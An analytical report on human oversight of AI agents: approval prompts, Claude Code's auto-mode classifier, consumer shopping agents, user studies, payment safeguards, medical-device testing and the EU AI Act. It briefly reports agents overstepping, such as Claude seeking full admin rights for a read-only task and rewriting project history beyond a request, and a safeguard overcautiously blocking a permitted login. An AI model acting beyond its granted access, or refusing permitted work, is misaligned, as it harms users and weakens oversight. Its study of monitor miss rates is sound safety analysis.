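The third group could be large, because the files did not belong to the testers, who could reasonably have assumed that a mistake would do no lasting damage in a test environment. People protecting their own photographs or savings might look more carefully. But the testers also had professional experience and knew they were being evaluated, which should have helped them. Nobody was frightened or in a hurry, and the experiments with robot guides leave it unclear how fear would change the result. The 13.6% is strong evidence against assuming that a prompt protects people merely because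 it appears, but it is not an estimate of how a novice would do in an emergency.

Plain wording may help. In an online experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background each had to allow or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant, described in everyday language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. That figure is only loosely comparable with the 13.6%, because Anthropic's testers saw just one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake either.

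### Rejecting a command and rejecting a plan

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. That rate does not in itself show carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their care in a survey, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

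Being careful in general, or knowing the risks, does not seem to be enough to make people check an agent's actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. A warning that agents can be dangerous is therefore unlikely to make users much better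 at checking commands.

Claude Code can research a task and propose a plan before it changes any files. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action.

One explanation is that people judge goals better than steps. A plan is written in ordinary sentences, and users know better than anyone what they wanted. The reasons developers in Wu's study gave for interrupting an agent fit this explanation. About 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

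But the two rejection rates are weak evidence for this. The option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which invites the user to say what should change, so many rejections are probably requests for edits. Plans may also contain more that a user would reasonably want to change, and they appear less often than commands. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to put the same danger into a plan for some people and into a command for others, which nobody appears to have done.

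Approving a good plan also does not make every step safe. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft. The developers put a lot of effort into plans but rarely watched the agent carry them out, and several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. However, an agent's actions can differ from its plan. In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, a goal a reviewer would have been right to approve, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

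It seems most sensible for a one-time operator to state and confirm the goal, and for the system to check that each step stays within it. Salerno and colleagues add that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, someone who refuses one command may soon face another that does the same thing in a different way.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

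Perhaps people would do better if they had time to investigate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent error, meaning that it passed the checks but did not meet the requirements. Smart glasses recorded where the programmers looked, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing.

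The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). For 79% of the errors they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than run the supplied checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the error. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, programmers produced evidence of the error and did not recognise it.

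Gaze did not reliably indicate good oversight. Overall, people moved their eyes less often when they found the error, but this pattern disappeared or reversed among programmers who found one silent error and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures either. An eye tracker might show that someone looked at a prompt, but these results do not justify a manufacturer using one to certify that the person judged the command properly.

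Time spent on a task was a better indicator. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding and fixing an error itself takes time, so forcing users to wait would not necessarily help.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

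The six self-described beginners fixed about 17% of the silent errors, compared with 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that people need to understand the work to check it, and a one-time operator cannot get that understanding from an approval prompt.

### The check that replaced the prompt

Auto mode uses a second AI model to review actions instead of asking the user. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, routine operations such as reading files skip the review. For anything riskier, the model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags.

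When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. This returns control to the user just when the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that the check classified as dangerous. The prompts will be unfamiliar to the user by then, but the testers' early results suggest that unfamiliarity offers little protection.

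Claude Code denies an action if the check that should give a verdict on it does not. Release notes in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* describe a similar default, introduced in September for certain dangerous deletions in auto mode. If the user does not answer within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion. This protects someone who has walked away from the computer, but not someone who clicks "yes" without reading.

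Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and later on every plan. To support the change, it also cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

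Many users had already weakened the prompts themselves, and about a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them. An automated check adds protection for these users. Only people who read every command could be worse off. Michael and Roesner (2026) object in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

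### The 11% that the check misses

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" does not keep them safe and that auto mode is better. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on deliberate attacks, which worry him more than accidents. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm.

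The 11% is a share of dangerous commands, which are presumably rare, not of all commands. In the study, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, about an eighth as many. If the same rates held in practice, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands with the check for the same number to get through. That could happen, because a main purpose of auto mode is to let agents work unattended for much longer.

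The check may also do worse on less obvious dangers. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that users review changes to them.

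Willison's approach suits a one-time operator particularly well because it does not depend on anyone paying attention. An agent that can reach only a copy of someone's files cannot delete the originals, whatever the user approves. However, many useful tasks require access to the originals.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The company says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. People who use the apps, some of them for agents that shop and write email, are less likely to be programmers than Claude Code users. They probably lose little when they stop seeing prompts about commands they could not have judged, but they are also less likely to notice when the check allows something it should have blocked.

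## Consumer agents that browse, write and buy: what the customer can check

Consumer agents work in places their users know well, such as an inbox or an online shop. Someone who cannot read a typed command can usually still tell whether a shopping cart holds one pizza or two. But it is harder to see which pages the agent skipped, what it assumed, and whether a website misled it.

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can spot an increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal, search for apartments within a budget, or notice that a shop has cut the price of a recently bought TV and start a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for Pro subscribers, whose plans start at $100 a month, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on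 2 December. Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*) and will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Their competitors include Meta's Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

A subscriber may use a consumer agent every day and still be a one-time operator the first time it asks to send a large sum to a stranger.

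### What the agent asks, hands back and refuses

Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks before using a connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: ask before everything, ask only before making changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, and, for some apps, do everything without asking. Actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing a security setting, spending money and sharing health information. These rules apply to ChatGPT in general, so Dots presumably follow them when working through connected apps.

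Purchases have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system, currently for US subscribers, that requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the customer reviews the items and total, selects a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a substitute token and never gets the card number. The scan shows that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read the details. OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over time, so it may relax this rule.

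xAI, the developer of Grok, publishes more detailed rules for its own agent, Grok Bot, in xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. Meta does not appear to have published a comparable set for Muse.

| | ChatGPT and Dots | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first | Every Wallet purchase; other actions depending on the user's settings | Actions that match the user's "ask first" rules or that an automated review stops |
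| Hands back to the user | The choice of card and the security check | Passwords, verification codes and payment confirmations |
| Refuses | Some sensitive actions, without showing a prompt | Commands on the user's own computer, if the user has chosen "never allow" |
| If the user does not answer | Not stated in the permission rules | Waits if the request arose in a chat the user is in; otherwise expires after about 10 minutes, and the action does not run |

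Letting a payment request expire when the customer doesn't respond is a sensible default, because the customer can ask the agent to try again. However, an expired request in Grok Bot may offer "Always allow this in the future". Choosing this does not run the missed action, but it adds a rule that allows similar actions later. A customer who only wanted the agent to finish one task could easily give it a standing permission by mistake.

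xAI also tells users not to approve an action if they cannot identify its target or effect, and to ask the bot for a plain-language explanation. This is good advice for someone with time to follow it, although the explanation then comes from the same agent that proposed the action.

OpenAI's earlier agents had firmer limits on money. Operator, its first browsing agent, could not do banking, according to Sherwood News. AARP reports that OpenAI trained Operator's successor to refuse bank transfers. According to Futurism, it was also trained to hand the browser to the user when a password or payment details were needed. Users had to actively supervise it while it sent email, PC Gamer notes. That product is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The current permission rules list financial transactions as actions that may need extra review, not as actions that ChatGPT always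 refuses.

OpenAI's Operator made a consequential mistake, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder, in 13 of 100 test tasks. OpenAI said its safeguards cut this rate by about 90%. A customer could catch either mistake if a prompt showed the recipient or the date. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's early claim that "you're always in control". That claim can be true only if customers notice such mistakes when the agent shows them.

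### People who reviewed an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browsing agent that proposes a plan, describes each step, keeps screenshots, and asks before doing anything irreversible. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

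In the first study, each participant had the agent do three tasks at once: add a pizza to a cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Participant and agent together got one of nine completed pizza tasks wrong, five of 10 recipe tasks and 10 of 12 aquarium tasks.

Many of the aquarium errors began with information the agent had not found. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but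 decided to trust it anyway.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three items, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the specification.

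The specification's lead is uncertain because each design had its own set of tasks, and some sets may have been harder than others. The specification was also the slowest design, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for each of the others. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did badly. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without revealing that the agent carried one of them out badly.

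For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
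| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the new one led to two more correct verdicts only because participants using the old one also rejected two right answers. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the increase in false confidence is barely statistically significant.

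If that increase is real, it is a serious drawback, since a customer who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look again. The researchers suspect that the green check marks caused it. These appeared beside every requirement that the agent's record showed as met, even if it had not been. Participants may have taken the agent's assessment of its own work for an independent check. They also tended to verify whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

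A typical customer would probably do worse than these participants, who worked in technology, had about five minutes per answer, and could use the web to redo the task themselves. A customer who spends four minutes checking each small purchase may save little or no time by using an agent.

### People who watched an agent shop

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause to consider an action. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement.

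Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trap in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their detailed figures show an improvement in 10 tasks, a tie at 100% in four, and a worse result in two. Averaged across all the tasks, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The effect varied widely:

| Trap | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
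|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance, such as consent to data sharing | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Details obscured until late in the purchase | 70% | 100% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

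Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognising it. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They said they had noticed no manipulation after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

Supervision also narrowed their attention. Several people looked only at the product the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one said. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took effort they could have spent on the website.

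Much of the improvement may also have come from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested six agents without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. They chose it for the supervision study because it was the most careful. If it behaved the same way in that study's recordings, supervisors had little to correct in those 11 tasks, where they avoided the trap about 98% of the time. In the five where Operator asked for a decision, supervisors avoided the trap only 54% of the time on average. People working alone avoided it 33% of the time on the same five, so a pause at the right moment seems to help.

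### Why the two studies differ

The scoring explains part of the difference. Every website in Tang's study contained a trap, and stopping the task generally counted as avoiding it, so someone who stopped every task would have scored almost perfectly. In the final Microsoft study, half of the agent's answers were right, so someone who rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Tang and colleagues measured people's sensitivity to bad actions, but with their design they could not measure how many harmless purchases the same caution would have blocked.

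Tang's supervisors also had an easier job. The trap was usually on the screen, and they could object before the agent continued. The Microsoft participants had to find an error in finished work, and sometimes the evidence was on a page the agent had never opened.

The studies also made different comparisons. Tang and colleagues compared people supervising an agent with people working alone, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared two displays for people who were all reviewing an agent. It may well be true that a careful agent with a supervisor avoids more traps than an unaided shopper, and also that a better display of the agent's work does little to improve the supervisor's judgement.

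The value of stopping a transaction depends on what the customer would lose by stopping. They lose almost nothing by abandoning an order for trash bags, but abandoning a rent payment due today could be expensive, and a fraudster can exploit that.

### An urgent payment to someone new

Suppose a customer has asked an agent to find an apartment. As the customer is boarding a train, the agent sends a request to pay a landlord a $1,200 deposit. The landlord wants the money within 20 minutes or will offer the apartment to someone else. The customer has never paid this person before, and has about 30 seconds to judge whether the landlord is genuine, the agent has misread a message, or the listing is a fraud.

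The agent's maker could handle this in at least five ways:

| Design | What the customer has to do | If they tap "yes" without reading | If they do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prompt | Judge the payment from memory | The money goes | Depends on the default |
| Prompt with amount, recipient and reversibility | Judge the payment from those details | The money goes | Depends on the default |
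| Approval followed by a delay | Notice a problem before the delay ends | They can still cancel | The request expires |
| Limit of $200 per payment | Nothing | The payment fails | The payment fails |
| Refusal | Make the payment themselves, or decide not to | There is nothing to tap | The money stays |

No published trial appears to compare these designs for payments by agents, so the evidence for each is indirect. A fair trial would count both the genuine payments each design blocked and the fraudulent ones it let through.

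A bare prompt ("Pay the deposit?") is the weakest option. Most of Claude Code's professional testers approved a dangerous command, even without the distractions of a customer who is boarding a train. Tang and colleagues also consider yes-or-no confirmations insufficient, because the user cannot tell what the agent has inspected. However, their participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, and everyone resisted a website's false claim of urgency, with or without the agent. But they were spending imaginary money and would have suffered no harm from missing the deadline.

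A more detailed prompt might read: "Send $1,200 to J. Miller, whom you have never paid before. You may not be able to get this money back." This would help a customer catch an extra zero or a payment to the wrong person, but not every error, since Yan's participants allowed many excessive actions even when the wording was plain. The payment service should take the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, because an agent's description can be wrong, as the pizza order showed. The warning about getting money back also has to fit the payment method. OpenAI says Wallet purchases keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, which a bank transfer would not have.

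However, the customer cannot tell from these details whether J. Miller owns the apartment. A clear, official-looking prompt could even make a fraud more convincing, since the improved display in the Microsoft study seems to have raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. The system would probably help more by asking something the customer can answer from experience, such as "Have you been inside this apartment?" It could then hold the payment if the answer is no. Similarly, dispatchers get better checks of a patient's breathing by asking callers what they see.

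With a delay, the customer approves the payment now, but the service holds it until the next morning and lets them cancel with one tap. By then they are off the train and can call the landlord or ask a friend. One of Tang's participants accepted the trash bags the agent had picked, then looked at the website again later and thought they might be too small. That is only one person and a trivial purchase, but a delay allows this kind of second look. A delay will not help customers who still believe the listing in the morning, and a genuine landlord may not wait.

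If the customer has approved the payment and then does nothing, the payment can reasonably go ahead when the delay ends. If they never answered the original request, the request should expire, as it does in Grok Bot when the agent started the work without them. A watch that detects no pulse should act if its wearer doesn't respond, but a customer who doesn't respond may be on a train with no signal. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. Otherwise, a fraudulent message that misled it about the apartment could also get it to skip the wait.

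A spending limit lets the customer make part of the decision in advance, when nobody is rushing them. Beeble describes limits on agents' card payments, such as $200 per transaction or a monthly cap. According to EnterpriseAM, OpenAI built a similar restriction into Instant Checkout, an earlier shopping feature whose payment tokens worked only for specific amounts and merchants. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon moved away from that feature. The restriction is still a good idea because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

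A limit of $200 per payment would stop the $1,200 deposit, but not six payments of $200. The customer would also need a cap on the total or, better, a limit of zero for people they have never paid, because a general limit high enough for real rent would also let through a fake deposit. If the agent can offer to raise the limit on the spot, the customer will again have to answer a yes-or-no question in a hurry.

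Refusing to make the payment is the strongest protection against a hasty approval. The agent can still collect the payment details and explain what the landlord wants, but the customer has to open their bank's app and send the money. That takes longer than a tap and gives the bank a chance to apply its own checks. The refusal is more dependable if the agent has no way to pay. According to Android Authority, ChatGPT can read balances and transactions in linked bank accounts but cannot change anything in them. An agent with full access that has only learned to refuse transfers could still make one by mistake.

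Refusing also stops legitimate payments, and automatic refusals can be clumsy. Understanding AI describes a safeguard that stopped ChatGPT agent from logging in to a supermarket's website on the mistaken grounds that the user hadn't asked for this. Shops' fraud filters may also block an agent's purchase even after the customer has approved it (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

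For the deposit, the best limit for new recipients seems to be zero, so the agent would prepare the transfer but refuse to send it. The customer would send it, ideally through a service that states whether the payment is reversible and holds it overnight. The customer might lose a real apartment this way, but a maker that lets the agent pay after one hurried tap is relying on the customer to spot a fraud that the agent has missed. For a $30 grocery order from a familiar shop, a prompt showing the items and the total is probably enough.

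## Testing, regulation and liability: who answers when the user fails

If a customer loses $1,200 to a fake landlord after one hurried tap, the customer, the bank or the company that made the agent may bear the loss. Medical device regulators try to prevent such disputes before a product goes on sale. They expect the manufacturer to watch people like the intended users try the product, and to treat most of their mistakes as possible design faults.

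### How the FDA expects manufacturers to test

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers list everything the user has to do and identify the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Harm includes worse medical care, so pressing a defibrillator's shock button would be a critical task. The severity of the harm matters more than its probability, because manufacturers can rarely predict how often people will make a mistake and often do not foresee the mistake at all.

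The manufacturer then tests the finished product on at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Several rules keep the test realistic:

- Participants get no training if real users would get little or none.
- The instructions are there to read, but nobody tells participants to read them.
- Participants do not describe their thoughts aloud as they work.
- The company's own employees do not take part, with rare exceptions.
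- With an over-the-counter AED, each person gets one attempt, because further attempts would be irrelevant to real use.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common faults, but too few to show that a product is safe. A fault that affects one user in 10 has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, and a fault that affects one in 20 has about a 54% chance. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. The FDA accepts small groups because it uses these tests to find out why people make errors, not to measure how often.

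The guidance is not legally binding. The agency reissued it in August 2026, and Research Collective, which advises device companies, found the core process unchanged. A companion guidance took effect the same month and covers which results manufacturers should submit. In a town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff said the manufacturer of a new device with critical tasks may not need to submit a user test if the device is simple and closely resembles existing products. Their example was a single-use lancet for drawing a drop of blood. The exception would be harder to justify for an AED, since untrained people have had very different results with models that do the same job.

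### Why instructions come last

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks three ways of dealing with a hazard. The FDA's guidance gives examples of each, and AEDs have equivalents:

| Order of preference | FDA's examples | In an AED |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A connector that cannot fit the wrong part; automating a step that people get wrong | Switching on when the lid opens |
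| Protective measures | Guards, interlocks, warning screens | A shock button that works only after the device finds a shockable rhythm |
| Information | Manuals, cautions, training | A leaflet in the cabinet |

Information comes last because users must remember it or look it up, but training fades and the instructions may be missing when someone needs them. A manufacturer should still improve the instructions unless a design change removes the error completely. But if people fail a critical task in the test, the FDA does not accept a promise of clearer instructions or more training without new data showing that the change works.

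Counting warning screens as protective measures seems generous when the user is a one-time operator. Like a manual, a screen that users can dismiss with one tap protects them only if they read and understand it. Approval prompts have the same weakness, but a fixed spending limit works even if the user reads nothing.

### Naloxone: testing a box on people who have never opened it

Narcan, a naloxone nasal spray used to reverse opioid overdoses, was approved for prescription use in the United States in 2015. In 2022 its manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, applied to sell it over the counter. Buyers would no longer need to see a pharmacist or attend a community programme, so they would have to be able to learn how to use the spray from the packaging alone.

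To speed up such applications, the FDA had already written and tested a model label itself. Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020), in *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone*, describe interviews with 710 adults and adolescents, many of whom used opioids or knew someone who did. Participants explained what they would do for a friend, and could look back at the label as often as they liked. A briefing document that the FDA (2023) prepared for its advisers gives the share who answered correctly:

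| Instruction | Everyone | People with limited literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| Give the first dose | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90.3% | 81.4% |
| All three | 81.1% | 67.5% |

The label met six of its eight goals. The three steps together fell short of their 85% goal. Calling 911 narrowly missed its 90% goal because the FDA applied its goals to the lower end of the confidence interval, which was 87.9%. Many people who got the 911 step wrong had seen the instruction but would have waited to see whether the dose worked. Participants were sitting calmly with the text in front of them, so the results show what they understood, not what they would do.

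The model label left space for instructions specific to each spray. Emergent added those instructions and tested a mock box on 71 untrained people, including 16 opioid users, 18 friends or relatives of users, and 19 people aged 15 to 17. Of the participants, 68 treated a manikin while a film played on a television to distract them, and the other three only described what they would do.

| Task | Errors | Errors the person corrected in time | Other difficulties |
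|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first dose | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Call 911 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Watch the person and give more doses | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Much of the trouble came from the box. Steps 1 and 2 were on a side panel and steps 3 to 5 on the back, so many people turned to the back and began with step 3, the call to 911. One person squeezed the spray without pushing the plunger, and another held it upside down. Several could not tell whether each device held one dose or more, including one who spent 30 seconds trying to work it out and complained that "it never said."

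People would probably make more errors in a real overdose. Participants had unlimited time to study the box first, the interviewer told them to use the directions, and they could explain their actions aloud. Emergent had not asked the FDA to review the plan. It also tested nobody aged 10 to 14, although children that age may have to help a parent.

Emergent first proposed swapping the two panels. FDA staff worried that people would then overlook steps 3 to 5. At a public meeting in February 2023, the company presented a larger box with all five steps on the back, as Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Emergent’s OTC Naloxone Single-Panel Instruction List Prompts Doubletake From US FDA Officials* reports. Emergent had not tested that version on users either, according to Citeline's *Green Light For First OTC Naloxone In US*.

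The advisers still voted 19 to 0 in favour. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) record that several would have preferred another test, but many did not want to delay the product for it. One said the new layout was unlikely to make people perform worse. The FDA approved the spray on 29 March.

The label in the approval documents (Emergent Devices, 2023) corrects most of the faults. It lists the five steps in order, names the nozzle and plunger in a picture, and explains that each device contains one dose. It also comes with fold-out directions, which the FDA had suggested because people may carry the spray without its box.

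Approving the spray without another test was reasonable, because opioid overdoses killed 80,926 people in the United States in 2021 and naloxone does little harm to someone who has not taken opioids. But the study shows only that testing can find faults in a label, since nobody measured whether the new box removed them. It is also debatable whether everyone who called 911 first was wrong. One adviser pointed out that the operator could explain how to use the spray, while another worried about the wait for an answer.

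### What the EU AI Act asks, and of whom

Developers of chatbots and shopping agents seem to face no comparable expectation to test their products on frightened beginners. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its rules on human oversight cover only *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as prioritising emergency calls. An ordinary shopping agent does not appear to be on the list. A general chatbot probably isn't either, even if people ask it about chest pain, because the classification depends largely on the purpose its maker declares.

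Article 14 sets duties for the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, for example with a button. A recital that Mishcon de Reya quotes adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

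The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is much weaker than requiring evidence that overseers catch errors. In Wu's survey, developers who knew of problems with AI agents were no more careful about approving actions, so awareness is a poor substitute for testing their performance.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the person or organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. A family, unlike a hospital, cannot do this.

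The Act does not expect families to do so. Its definition of a deployer, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10), shown with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that private individuals have no deployer obligations when their use is purely personal. Someone who uses an agent to book a holiday is therefore exempt, while a freelancer who uses it to book a client's travel probably is not.

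This exemption is fair to users, but it leaves a gap in their protection. Article 14 describes most of its safeguards as things the provider supplies to a deployer for the people assigned to oversee the system. At home there is no deployer, and nobody is assigned to oversee the system. The provider's general duty to make a high-risk system easy to oversee still applies, but the Act does not explain what that means when the only possible overseer is an untrained customer. A regulator could reasonably interpret this duty as requiring the provider to test the system on such customers, or to build it so that it does not need their supervision.

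None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope.

### Good Samaritan laws protect the rescuer

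A bystander who uses an AED in the United States faces little legal risk. The federal Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000 gives immunity from civil claims to anyone, trained or not, who uses or tries to use one in an apparent emergency, with exceptions such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The Act also protects the organisation that bought the device if it meets conditions such as maintaining it properly.

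The federal act applies only where state law does not already give immunity, and it covers the use of defibrillators but not chest compressions. Someone who breaks a patient's rib during CPR has to rely on their state's *Good Samaritan law*. These laws protect people who give emergency help in good faith, usually without pay, though the details vary by state.

These laws are much less likely to protect the developer of an AI coach such as ChatCPR, because the developer is supplying a product or service from a distance. A caller who follows the coach's instructions is still a volunteer helping a patient, and would presumably have the same protection as someone following a friend's advice. Some states also give emergency call centres immunity, which a developer might try to claim if its coach worked inside the 911 service. No court appears to have decided this, and ChatCPR's developers have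 asked for clarity.

It seems right to protect the caller from liability but not the developer. The caller acts once, under pressure, and might not help if they feared a lawsuit. The developer can study thousands of calls and correct a bad instruction, and the prospect of liability gives it a reason to do so. Complete immunity would remove that reason, though a developer that follows an approved protocol could fairly ask for some protection.

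### Software under the new product-liability directive

In the European Union, people injured by faulty software will soon have a clearer claim against its maker. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

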